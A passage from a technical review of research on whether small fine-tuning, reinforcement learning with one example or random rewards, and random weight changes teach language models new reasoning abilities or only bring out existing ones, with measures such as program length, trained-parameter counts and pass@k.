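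The experiment can't establish that last claim, because it didn't start from a base model. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had already been through its developer's post-training, and it solved around four in five MATH problems before the LIMO or s1 training. Even if the new training only brought out an existing ability, some of that ability may have come from the earlier post-training. LIMA has other faults, but it did start from a base model.

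The examples also came largely through stronger models. Gemini scored 60.0% on AIME 2024, and the model trained on Gemini's reasoning scored within one problem of that. R1's solutions are a product of large-scale reinforcement learning. Ye and colleagues describe their method as an alternative that needs much less compute than the search behind R1, but they leave out that their training set depends on somebody having run that search.

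LIMA and s1K each contain a thousand examples, but s1K's are much longer and could teach a good deal more. LIMA's examples average about 750 tokens. *m1* (2025), a medical reasoning study that compared its own data with s1K, reports that s1K's run from about 2,500 to over 15,000. A chat reply displays a tone and a layout, while a solution of 10,000 tokens can contain dozens of decisions about what to try, when to check a result and when to give up on an approach.

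Part of the inference still holds. A few hundred solutions can't contain the mathematics needed for ten different tests, and LIMO improved on Chinese exam questions although none of its training problems were in Chinese. The model must already have had the facts and techniques. The solutions didn't have to be right, either. Muennighoff and colleagues' automatic grader marked only 53.6% of the s1K answers correct. This makes it hard to argue that the model learned mathematics from them, but it fits the idea that the model learned to work at length and recheck its work.

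But the model may have lacked the habit of checking. Ye and colleagues call training on such solutions elicitation. Others, including Yue and colleagues in their repeated-sampling study, hold that distillation can give a model new reasoning patterns. The LIMO scores fit both descriptions because they don't show whether the starting model ever reasoned this way on its own.

### Twenty-nine solutions and the size of the model

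*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, found that fine-tuning on only 29 solutions written by R1 gave the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Instruct substantial reasoning performance. The 1.5-billion and 7-billion versions gained little or got worse. They did become better at predicting held-out solutions, so they had apparently learned to sound more like R1.

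The study concludes that general reasoning may already be partly latent in large models. Every model received the same 29 solutions, so the failure of the smaller ones is good evidence that the solutions don't carry the ability by themselves and that the difference came from the larger model.

That could be a latent ability to reason, but it could also be a greater ability to learn, since larger models generally need fewer examples to pick up something new. The researchers got substantial gains from the large model when they adjusted only 0.03% as many parameters, so its advantage isn't merely that it has more to adjust. But the result doesn't rule out that the large model is learning quickly through a small change.

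### Reinforcement learning on one problem

Reinforcement learning avoids some of these complications because the model trains on its own attempts rather than on a teacher's reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on MATH-500 from 36.0% to 73.6% by training it on a single geometry problem. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, gave the same score.

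A problem about sailing worked almost as well. The wind's pressure on a sail is P = kAV³, where A is the sail's area and V is the wind's speed. The pressure on 2 square feet is 4 pounds at 8 miles per hour, and the task is to find the speed at which the pressure on 4 square feet is 32 pounds. The first set of values gives k = 4/(2 × 8³) = 1/256, so V³ = 2,048 and V is about 12.7 miles per hour.

The model could already solve this problem before training. It usually got every step right up to the cube root, and 57.8% of its answers were 12.7 or 12.70. The dataset's answer is 12.8, which is slightly wrong and which the model gave 6.3% of the time. Training therefore mostly rewarded incorrect rounding, but the model's score on other problems still doubled.

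Wang and colleagues tested how much the rewarded answer mattered by varying it. Their version of GRPO also included an entropy term, which pushes the model to spread its probability over more tokens and so try more varied responses. In the last row below, that term was the only training signal.

| Rewarded answer to the sail problem | MATH-500, % |
|---|---|
| No training | 36.0 |
| 12.8, as in the dataset | 74.8 |
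| 12.7, more accurate | 73.4 |
| 4, a wrong answer the model sometimes gives | 57.0 |
| 929725, which earned almost no rewards | 64.4 |
| No reward, entropy term only | 63.4 |

With 929725 as the target, the model gained 28 points, nearly three quarters of the gain from the dataset's answer, without learning anything about sails, cube roots or any other subject. The base model's failures suggest why. Given one equation to solve, it wrote "Highlight" repeatedly and never gave an answer. The researchers attribute much of the improvement, whether from training on one problem or the full set, to correcting the model's format. They also chose the version of each model that scored best on the test itself, which slightly inflates all these numbers.

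The remaining 10 points need a better explanation, and Wang and colleagues maintain that training on the sail problem improves more than the model's formatting. Within 100 steps, the model solved the problem nearly every time, but its average score on six maths tests rose another 3.4 points by step 1,540. Much later, its written reasoning on the sail problem turned into multilingual gibberish with the correct calculation mixed in, while its answers to other problems stayed readable and accurate.

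"One example" is an odd description of training that involved so much practice. The model made 1,024 attempts at the problem at every step, which adds up to about 1.9 million by step 1,860, when it performed best. A chess program that learns by playing against itself also gets very little outside information, only the rules and the results, and nobody would say that its final strength was latent in the untrained network. But here the model practiced on a single problem that it could already nearly solve, and its scores also rose in number theory and probability. Latent ability explains that much better than practice does.

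It is less clear how well this result generalizes to other models. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct went from 40.8% to 45.8% on MATH-500 after training on the sail problem alone, and to 43.2% after training on all 1,209 problems. One problem did as well as the full set here because both gains were small. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on a single specially designed problem can improve results in physics, chemistry and biology, and that it improved them more than larger datasets did.

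### Random and wrong rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced the slightly wrong answer with several kinds of completely meaningless reward, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on each and measuring the gain on MATH-500.

| What earned a reward | Gain, points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the model gave most often | 27.1 |
| The correct answer, one training problem only | 26.0 |
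| An incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Chance | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the right format | 13.8 |

A random reward carries no information about which solutions are good, so an ability that appears under it can hardly have come from the reward. But it is odd that training on random rewards has any effect. GRPO gives each answer an advantage A, which is positive if the answer's reward is above the group's average and negative if it is below. When the rewards are random, A is as likely to be positive as negative whatever the answer contains, so the upward and downward pushes on every token should cancel out.

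*Spurious Rewards* locates the asymmetry in a safety device called clipping. For each token, GRPO increases

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε) · A )

where ρ is the token's new probability divided by its old one, and the clip function keeps ρ between the two limits. With ε = 0.2, once a token has become 20% more probable, further upward pushes have no effect but downward ones still do. A token that starts at 5% reaches this limit at 6%, and from there the random pushes tend to drag it back. A token that starts at 90% never reaches it, because the limit would be 108%. Over many steps, the model drifts towards whatever it was already inclined to write.

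One such inclination in Qwen2.5-Math is to reason in code, which correlates with better answers. A model whose strongest habits don't help would shift toward them just as readily, but without improving. When the researchers tried the same rewards on Llama and OLMo2 models, scores improved little or fell.

The baseline scores may also be too low. In a follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the same researchers found an irrelevant prompt that, without any training, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, nearly as much as training with random rewards did. Karan and Du had already got a similar gain from this model just by lowering the sampling temperature. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in similar papers with official or standardised results for the same models. They argue that if reinforcement learning has improved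 a model's reasoning, the trained model should at least outperform the original model given a few worked examples in the prompt.

If a meaningless prompt has the same effect as random rewards, Qwen already had the mathematical ability and the rewards did not teach it. But much of the gain from *correct* rewards on this model and test may also be the kind that a meaningless prompt can produce, so the result is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning in general.

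### Where the effects disappear

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, replied that results like these depend on how well the model already does on the task. They measured this with pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. Across a range of models and tasks, training on one example or with inaccurate rewards worked when the model already had a high pass@k. When it didn't, these methods produced little learning, but ordinary reinforcement learning with accurate rewards still helped.

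The smallest training signals work only on tasks the model can already do, which confirms that they elicit existing abilities. But for the same reason, they can't show that *all* reinforcement learning is elicitation. On the harder tasks, correct rewards had an effect that random ones could not. Training with correct rewards may have taught the model something new, or it may only have found successes too rare for a random signal to strengthen. Pass@k with a modest k can't distinguish between these two explanations.

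Another reply is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. If a model has memorised the answers, training could improve its score by making it recall them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest of a MATH-500 problem from its first 60% in 54.6% of cases, against 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The gains from random rewards also largely vanished on AIME 2025, which is newer than the model. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), Qwen's technical report acknowledges possible contamination, because the training and validation problems in MATH closely resemble each other.

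*Reasoning or Memorization?* therefore tested the idea using a program that generates new arithmetic problems of any length. On these problems, accurate rewards steadily improved performance beyond the base model's limits, while random or incorrect rewards did not. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) hypothesizes that spurious rewards switch Qwen from general reasoning to retrieving stored answers. That would still count as elicitation, but the training would be eliciting memorized test answers.

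Contamination seems to explain a large part of Qwen's results on MATH-500, but it may not explain everything if the later experiments in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) hold up.

In one study, researchers trained a version of OLMo-2 with coin-toss rewards on strings of random tokens, which gave the model no problem to solve and no answer to remember. When they kept an instruction to solve the maths problem and show the reasoning, accuracy on held-out questions rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Training on the random tokens alone produced a very different result. They saw the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

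Neither the rewards nor the random strings contained any mathematics, so the 48-point gain is a very clear case of elicitation. The instruction got the model to write the way it does when solving problems, and some of the random updates made it write that way more often. The result also shows that Llama and OLMo models can benefit from random rewards under the right conditions, which the earlier failures had made doubtful.

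Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. *Exploration vs Exploitation* holds that clipped training under random rewards mainly changes how spread out the model's predictions are. *Checking the Checkers* describes a competing explanation, in which the bias from clipping is too small to provide a training signal and the model's strength matters more. The review leaves the question open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

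### Training on the model's own text

The weakest signal anyone has tried uses no rewards or prompts. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) had base models generate text from an empty context, then fine-tuned them on about 5 million tokens of it without filtering the text or checking it for errors.

Qwen2.5-0.5B improved on several tests of reasoning, mathematics and code. On two multiple-choice tests, the gains lasted through all 40 passes over the data. On GSM8K, training on text sampled at a high temperature raised the score sharply at first, but it then fell back towards its starting level. Training on ordinary web and book text didn't have these effects, so a little more training doesn't by itself explain the gains. LLaMA-3.2-1B, trained the same way, improved modestly on comprehension tests, didn't improve at mathematics, and got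 considerably worse at programming.

The source of the text mattered more than its quality. Qwen2.5-0.5B learned most from its own writing, less from that of Qwen2.5-7B, and even less from that of Qwen3-8B, a stronger model with a different training recipe. Text from LLaMA-3.2-1B helped least and often did harm. The researchers checked whether the helpful text resembled the test questions, and found that samples with no measurable similarity to GSM8K raised the model's GSM8K score just as much.

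The researchers call their explanation latent capability resurfacing. They propose that weak training can strengthen abilities that a base model has but doesn't fully show, provided the text suits that model. The need for suitable text is a hypothesis, and they haven't measured what makes a text suitable. A separate experiment on Pythia, a family of open models, counts against memorisation as the cause. After similar training, the models' ability to recite held-out passages word for word fell by over 95%, while their test scores held steady or improved.

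Training a model on its own unfiltered text is a cleaner test of elicitation than LIMO or s1, because that text can't contain knowledge the model lacked. But the models tested were very small, and the gains were partly temporary. The abilities elicited from Qwen2.5-0.5B fall far short of competition mathematics.

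## The size of the change in bits and parameters

A thousand chat examples, a three-example prompt and a new output layer are all small next to pretraining, but it isn't obvious how to compare them with each other. Vergara-Browne and colleagues (ICML 2026) put them on one scale by asking how long a computer program has to be to get a given score out of a given model.

### The hypothesis in terms of program length

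They treat a task T as a supply of inputs together with a rule for scoring outputs. In grade-school maths the inputs are word problems, and an output scores 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. A program's score is its average over the inputs. The complexity of the task at a target score δ is then the length of the shortest program that reaches the target:

C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

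The program must be self-contained. A program that gets 90% of word problems right has to read English, plan the steps and do the sums, so it is presumably very long. But suppose the program can also use the weights θ of a language model, and that these don't count towards its length:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P with access to θ) ≥ δ }

If the second complexity is at most b bits, the model is "(b, δ)-adaptable" to the task. The difference between the two complexities measures how much information the model contains about the task.

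The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that many useful tasks are complex by themselves, but that a pretrained model is (b, δ)-adaptable to them with relatively small b and relatively high δ. The claim no longer refers to knowledge, capabilities or formats, so nobody has to decide whether writing out one's working is a format or a skill. Only the length of the instructions matters. But "relatively small" and "relatively high" are still vague. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to choose exact values, so they plot the whole trade-off between length and score.

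### How examples, adapters and prompts become programs

No algorithm can compute these complexities in general. Any program that works, however, gives an upper bound, since the shortest program can't be longer than one that somebody has already written. Vergara-Browne and colleagues wrote theirs in Python and counted the bits in the script and its data files. They treated standard software libraries as part of the machine, at no cost. Their programs are of three kinds:

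- **Examples.** The program contains compressed training examples. It fine-tunes the model on them and then answers the test questions.
- **Adapter weights.** The program contains a finished adapter, which is a small set of extra weights for the model. Each number normally takes 16 bits.
- **Prompts.** The program contains a compressed prompt and puts it in front of every question.

Arithmetic coding uses the language model's predictions to compress the examples. It encodes a token to which the model gives probability p in −log₂ p bits, so a token with a probability of one half takes 1 bit and a token with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes 10. A worked solution of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, takes 100 bits, while the same solution as plain text might take 3,000. Better pretraining shortens these programs because the model needs fewer examples and each example takes fewer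 bits.

### Results on three tasks

The researchers tested SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and Olmo3 (7 billion and 32 billion) on GSM8K, English-to-French translation, and IFEval, which checks whether a response follows rules such as avoiding commas.

Without adaptation, the models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%. Most of those bits are overhead, since the script that runs an unadapted model takes 2,952. Most of the shortest programs on the researchers' curves are prompts, and the script that runs a model with a prompt takes 3,704 bits. If this program is a prompt, its examples add only 654 bits, about the size of 82 characters of plain text.

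Further gains required much longer programs. A program of 151 kilobytes, about 275 times as long, raised the same model's score to 78.4%, and the longest programs did little better. In translation, 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation. On IFEval, all three models needed a little over a megabyte to reach their best scores. Prompts generally did best at the shortest lengths, fine-tuning on examples at medium lengths, and adapters at the longest.

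Vergara-Browne and colleagues compare these figures with the amount of text used in pretraining, about 24 terabytes for Olmo3-7B. This makes the evidence for the hypothesis look slightly stronger than it is, because it compares compressed programs with uncompressed text. But 545 bytes is tiny compared with either the text or the model's 7 billion parameters, which take up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each.

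### Before and after post-training

The researchers also compared checkpoints, saved copies of a model from different points in its training. Their best program for Olmo3-7B with random weights scored 1.1% on GSM8K. The best for the pretrained checkpoint scored 67.6% and was about 5 million bits (625 kilobytes) long. After post-training, programs longer than 10,000 bits improved the score little. The researchers conclude that pretraining makes strong performance accessible and that post-training "collapses" the complexity of reaching it.

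The collapse in program length is consistent with both the hypothesis and the opposite view, because the length doesn't count the post-trained weights or anything that post-training put into them. The program would have become just as short if post-training had taught the model arithmetic from nothing. The figure of 5 million bits is better evidence because it is for a program that starts from the pretrained weights. For SmolLM3, post-training raised the best GSM8K score from 58.4% to 82.8%. No program that the researchers built from the pretrained weights came near the higher score.

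Another reason for caution about the collapse is that the developers of both models included training data for GSM8K and IFEval in post-training. Vergara-Browne and colleagues say this could partly explain the effect, and they ran two more tasks to check. A second reason is that their pretrained checkpoints appear to come from before mid-training, which includes many worked examples of reasoning. Mid-training covered 150 billion tokens for Olmo3-7B, while post-training for the whole Olmo3 family used 45 billion. The finished base model scored 78.5% on GSM8K with no adaptation when Gan and Isola (2026) tested it in *Neural Thickets*, a study of random changes to a model's weights. Different prompts may partly explain that score, but some of the effect attributed to post-training probably came from mid-training.

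SmolLM3 also shows how loose an upper bound can be. Starting from its pretrained checkpoint, the GSM8K score kept rising until the program reached about 50 billion bits, or 6.2 gigabytes. That is the size of the model, so the program presumably stores a complete new set of weights without using the old ones. But the training set used to produce the new weights is only about 30 million bits. A program that stored this data and repeated the training should get the same result with less than a thousandth of the length. So although a short program is good evidence that an adaptation needs little information, a long one may only mean that nobody has found a shorter one.

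### Replies to two critics

Olmo3-32B needed far more information to gain its last few points on GSM8K than to gain the rest. This supports Vergara-Browne and colleagues' reply to Raghavendra and colleagues that the definition must include the target score. The reply is fair, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute. If a model fails to reach 90% with a short program, a defender can always say that 70% was high enough.

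Chen and colleagues counted a change as superficial only if a new output layer could reproduce it, and found that maths reasoning didn't fully qualify. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried the same change on Olmo3-7B and got programs that were both long and inaccurate. They see no reason to limit "superficial" to what an output layer can learn. But Chen and colleagues were asking a different question, *where* in the model the change takes place. A prompt of a few hundred bytes affects the processing in every layer, so a short adaptation isn't necessarily confined to the output layer.

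### Why program length can't settle the dispute over reinforcement learning

Program length doesn't measure computing time, so a program that answers in a second counts the same as an equally long one that takes a century. This is a problem for any attempt to apply the measure to reinforcement learning, though that is an inference from the definitions and Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't make the argument.

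In an example with invented sizes, a Go program of 10 kilobytes, or 80,000 bits, contains the rules, a way to generate a random network, and code that improves the network by making it play against itself. After running for weeks, it plays superbly. A second program stores the finished network as 20 million numbers of 16 bits each and plays just as well immediately. It is 320 million bits long, 4,000 times as long as the first.

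The shorter program sets the bound, so playing strong Go has a complexity of at most 80,000 bits. By this measure the task is fairly simple, and no language model can contain more than 80,000 bits of information about it. But the skill came almost entirely from computation, as a self-taught chess program's does, and wasn't already in the random network.

A similar program could start from a base model and contain maths problems, an automatic check and the code for GRPO instead of the rules of Go. If 10,000 problems and their answers compress to 100 bits each, the data take up a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. The program trains the model for as long as necessary and then runs it on the test. The training might only make the model's occasional good solutions more frequent, or it might build up, over thousands of rounds, methods that the base model never used. The program is the same length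 in both cases, so we can't tell from its length which of them happened.

The difficulty is even clearer with formal proofs. A program of only a few kilobytes, with no language model, can try every possible proof in order of length until a proof checker accepts one. It will eventually prove any theorem that has a proof in the formal system, but the search usually takes far too long to be practical.

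A time limit would rule out such programs, but a limit of a few seconds per question would also rule out the programs that fine-tune a model on examples before answering, which supply much of the evidence for the hypothesis. Any longer limit that still excluded the first kind would be as arbitrary as the threshold for "relatively small". None of the study's programs was built with reinforcement learning, so the results bear on the RL dispute only indirectly.

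### Thirteen trained numbers

Another approach is to measure what reinforcement learning leaves behind in the model when the search is over. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, did this by giving the training very little room. They froze the model and let GRPO adjust only a tiny adapter, TinyLoRA, which changes a weight matrix W to

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

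U, Σ and V describe the strongest directions in W, and the P's are fixed random matrices. Training sets only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ. Many layers can share these numbers, so the total number of trained parameters can be as low as one.

Reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91% by training 13 parameters, and to 95% by training 120. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with adapters of the same sizes reached only 83% and 84%. Morris and colleagues suspect that SFT needs more parameters because it trains the model to reproduce every token of a demonstration, including wording that has nothing to do with the answer. In reinforcement learning, each attempt provides at most one useful bit, which is whether the answer was right. Four attempts at each of 7,500 problems, repeated over three passes, provide at most 90,000 bits, and the 13 parameters can store only 208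 bits.

The Go example doesn't undermine this result, because the adapter contains no search. The model answers about as quickly with the 13 numbers as without them, and training can have added at most 208 bits to the model, however long it took. That is far too little to encode arithmetic or English, but it might be enough for a short rule or a useful habit. So the model may have lacked something before training, but whatever it lacked was small. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and needed to change its style, for instance by giving longer answers.

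The 15-point gain may be partly an artefact of a low starting score. In a second set of results, which takes its starting scores from another study, the same model begins at 88.2% on GSM8K and gains less than 4 points from 13 numbers. Harder tests leave more room for improvement. After training on difficult maths problems, the models had these average scores on six tests, including GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024:

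| Trained numbers | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, % | Share of full gain, % | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, % | Share of full gain, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3 | 0 | 37.2 | 0 |
| 13 | 50.1 | 66 | not reported | not reported |
| 196 | 53.2 | 87 | 43.7 | 29 |
| 392 | 54.4 | 95 | 52.8 | 70 |
| 100,352 | 54.6 | 96 | 55.0 | 80 |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2 | 100 | 59.5 | 100 |

The second model gained more from full training than the first, and an adapter with a few hundred parameters recovered a smaller share of that gain. Even an adapter with 100,000 parameters missed a fifth of it. On AIME 2024, the larger adapter scored 30%, while full training reached 40%. The missing gain could be new learning that needs more parameters, or a small adapter on a frozen model could be harder to train. The AIME gap is three problems, which is weak evidence for either explanation.

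As in the LIMO and s1 experiments, the starting model had already been post-trained, so the 208 bits measure only the change made in the last stage of training. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. All their tests are in mathematics.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) is more informative about base models because it measures the performance gap between pretrained-only models and fully fine-tuned ones. Training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap, while closing 95% took thousands to tens of thousands. A logistic (S-shaped) curve fits the relation between the number of trained parameters and the share of the gap closed, across several kinds of task and several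 model families. Closing the first half of the gap therefore takes far fewer parameters than closing the second, a pattern similar to that of Olmo3-32B's programs. These parameter counts are also upper bounds, since a better choice of parameters might need fewer.

### Random changes to the weights

Gan and Isola went further and removed the learning algorithm. Their method, RandOpt, makes 5,000 copies of a model and adds a small random number to every weight in each copy. It scores each copy on 200 training problems and keeps the best 50. These answer the test questions by majority vote. The researchers gave GRPO and other methods the same amount of computation for training. Some of the results, in percentages of questions answered correctly, were:

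| Model and test | Unchanged model | Unchanged model with voting | After GRPO | RandOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, GSM8K | 79.8 | 82.5 | 83.2 | 87.1 |
| Olmo3-7B base, GSM8K | 78.5 | 79.5 | 78.2 | 85.0 |
| Olmo3-7B base, MATH-500 | 31.3 | 36.2 | 52.0 | 59.3 |
| Olmo3-7B base, MBPP (programming) | 29.1 | 39.1 | 58.5 | 40.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 47.0 | 49.2 | 45.1 | 59.5 |

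The random changes carry no information about mathematics, so all of that information comes from choosing among the copies. Picking one copy out of 5,000 takes about 12.3 bits (2^12.3 is roughly 5,000), so picking 50 takes at most 615 bits. A program could store those choices and regenerate the random changes when needed. A few hundred bits of selection therefore nearly doubled a true base model's score on MATH-500.

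The comparison with GRPO is less impressive because RandOpt gets 50 answers to each question and GRPO gets only one. Voting also improves the other methods, and on the programming test it accounts for nearly all of RandOpt's gain. The GRPO runs also look weak, since two of the five in the table scored below the unchanged model. The researchers capped sequences at 1,024 tokens, which leaves no room for the long chains of thought that reinforcement learning tends to encourage.

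Part of the improvement is formatting. Gan and Isola sorted the gains of one model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on GSM8K, where RandOpt reached 86.7%. The gains included 19.0% of the questions, on which the original model had found the right answer but written it in a form that the strict checker rejected, and another 12.3%, on which its answer had been wrong. Those figures imply a starting score of about 56%, far below the 79.8% in the main comparison, so the checker must have been stricter here. The 12.3% is still a real improvement in answers, although some of it presumably comes from voting.

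Gan and Isola explain the results by how common useful weight settings are near a model's current weights. Settings that improve performance on a task are rare near a small or untrained model, but near a large pretrained model they form a "thicket" dense enough that random guesses often hit one. Most are specialists, which help with one task and harm others. In the Qwen2.5 family, the share of random changes that left the GSM8K score at least as high rose from zero with 0.5 billion parameters to 64% with 32 billion. The 64% overstates the effect because the models' answers varied at random, so even an unchanged model would equal or beat its own earlier score about half the time.

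The same picture may help to explain why random rewards sometimes work, since changing the parameters in almost any direction could improve the model. But we can infer little from it about long runs of reinforcement learning. RandOpt did not improve models without pretraining, and its gains levelled off as the number of guesses grew. Gan and Isola leave open how far such guessing can extend a model's existing abilities, and suggest that further progress may need a more structured search outside the thicket.

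### How many bits a model absorbs

The studies so far measure the finished change. Donoway and colleagues measure how much a model takes in from its training data, using a quantity called excess description length (EDL):

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n · L_test

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on example i just before it trains on that example, and L_test is its average loss on new examples after training. Both measure, in bits, how surprising the correct answers are to the model. EDL adds up the surprise that training removed.

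Suppose two models start with a loss of 9 bits per answer and end with 1 bit after training on 1,000 examples. The first drops to 1 bit after a single example, so its EDL is 9 − 1 = 8 bits. The second improves steadily over all 1,000 examples, with an average excess of about 4 bits, so its EDL is about 4,000 bits. Testing the models only before and after training would give the same result for both. Donoway and colleagues would call the first case elicitation and the second teaching.

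They also expect the EDL per example to fall in elicitation as the training set grows, because the model learns less from each new example. In teaching, they expect that it can rise at first, while the model still lacks some of the pieces it needs before any of them are useful. Random labels give an EDL near zero, which is a check that the measure doesn't simply track effort.

The best evidence that EDL detects prior knowledge comes from an experiment in which the researchers first taught models to multiply in one notation. The models then needed 10 to 100 times less information to learn a task that required multiplication. *Bits That Count* reports that, across several model families and tasks from arithmetic to science questions, elicitation needed orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach a comparable score.

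EDL has the same limitation as the benchmark curves, though. It depends only on the losses during and after training, so it would misclassify slow elicitation as teaching. It also covers only supervised fine-tuning so far, as Donoway and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't yet be applied to the dispute over reinforcement learning.

In their results, small adapters began to fall behind full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits of EDL per trainable parameter in elicitation, but only above about 1 bit per parameter in teaching. An adapter of a given size may therefore absorb very different amounts of information in the two cases, so the number of trained parameters is at best a rough guide to that amount.

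### Judging the release of open weights

These ideas can help a developer decide whether to publish a model's weights. Anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune them, so the developer needs to know how easily fine-tuning might bring out a dangerous ability. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest measuring how much information the model contains about a dangerous task, which is the difference between the task's complexity without the model and with it. If the difference is small, publishing the weights doesn't make the task much easier.

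The suggestion is sensible in principle but hard to carry out. It requires knowing how complex the task is without any pretrained model, which the researchers say they can't estimate well. It also requires showing that no short program exists, which upper bounds can't do. If a developer tries a hundred prompts and adapters and all of them fail, that is some evidence that no short program exists, but an untried one might still work.

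The computing time needed to find a short program also matters. If eliciting an ability takes 200 bits that only an enormous training run can find, the model may be fairly safe from an attacker with a laptop. But the search has to succeed only once. The 13 numbers that Morris and colleagues trained would fit in a text message, and anyone with the same model could use them without repeating the search.

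## Repeated sampling: whether reinforcement learning goes beyond the base model

The obvious way to test whether reinforcement learning leads a model to new solutions is to give the base model the same problem many times and check whether any of its answers is correct. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, and concluded that current reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) doesn't take models beyond what their base models can already do. Much of the debate since then has been about whether their measure, pass@k, can support that conclusion.

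### How pass@k works

Pass@k requires only one correct answer in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, it fails all k attempts with probability (1 − p)^k, so for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The score on a benchmark is the average over its problems. With k = 1, it is ordinary accuracy.

Nobody knows p, so researchers have to estimate pass@k from samples. Drawing exactly k answers gives a single yes or no per problem, which is noisy. Yue and colleagues use a standard method from research on code generation. They draw a larger number of answers, n, count the correct ones, c, and compute

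1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. The fraction is the chance that k answers picked at random from the n are all wrong. If one answer in four is correct and k is 2, three of the six possible pairs contain no correct answer, so the estimate is 50%. This estimator is unbiased, which means that over many repetitions it averages out to the true pass@k. Putting the observed success rate of 25% into the first formula would give 44%, and that shortcut is too low on average. When k equals n, the estimator is back to a single yes or no, so the right-hand end of a pass@k curve gets no help from extra samples.

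An average over problems can hide large differences between them. Suppose a benchmark has two problems and a base model solves each of them 1% of the time. Its pass@1 is 1% and its pass@256 is about 92%. After training, the model always solves the first problem and never the second, so it scores 50% at every k. The trained model scores far higher with one attempt, but the base model overtakes it at k = 69.

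### The 2025 finding

In mathematics, Yue and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B. They compared each with a version that the SimpleRL-Zoo project had trained with GRPO, and also tested two stronger RLVR models, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B. The benchmarks ranged from GSM8K to AIME 2024. For most problems, they sampled 128 or 1,024 answers of up to 16,384 tokens each. They used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, which excludes the least likely next tokens, whose probabilities add up to about 5%. The prompts for both the base and trained models contained no worked examples.

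The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and passed them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points with 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, Oat-Zero and DAPO were nearly 30 points ahead of their base models at first but fell behind as the number of attempts grew. The researchers found the same pattern in programming and in maths problems with pictures, although the starting models in those tests had already had some post-training.

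The paper also lists which AIME 2024 problems the 7-billion-parameter models solved at least once. The base model solved 23 of the 30, and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In the part of a programming benchmark that the paper lists, the trained model solved one problem that its starting model missed, but failed on four that the starting model solved.

The researchers also ran GRPO themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested the model as training went on. The scores are percentages.

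| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

First-attempt accuracy on the training problems more than quadrupled while coverage slowly fell. But the paper's claim that base models *consistently* have higher coverage at large k is too strong, because with a different algorithm, Reinforce++, the trained model scored about half a point higher than the base model at k = 256 on all three sets of problems. A safer conclusion is that RLVR greatly raised first-attempt accuracy and hardly changed coverage, though long training could reduce coverage. This fits a later result by Karan and Du, who got much of GRPO's gain from a base model just by sampling differently.

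A correct final answer can be a lucky guess, so the researchers read the reasoning on problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had 25 such problems and gave at least one sound solution to 24 of them. The trained model did so for 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, the researchers first removed problems that looked easy to guess. The base model gave sound solutions to 5 of 6 problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model to 4 of 6. These samples are small, but they make it hard to attribute the base model's successes to luck.

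Yue and colleagues then asked whether the base model could have written the trained model's answers. They measured perplexity,

exp( −(1/T) Σ log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}) )

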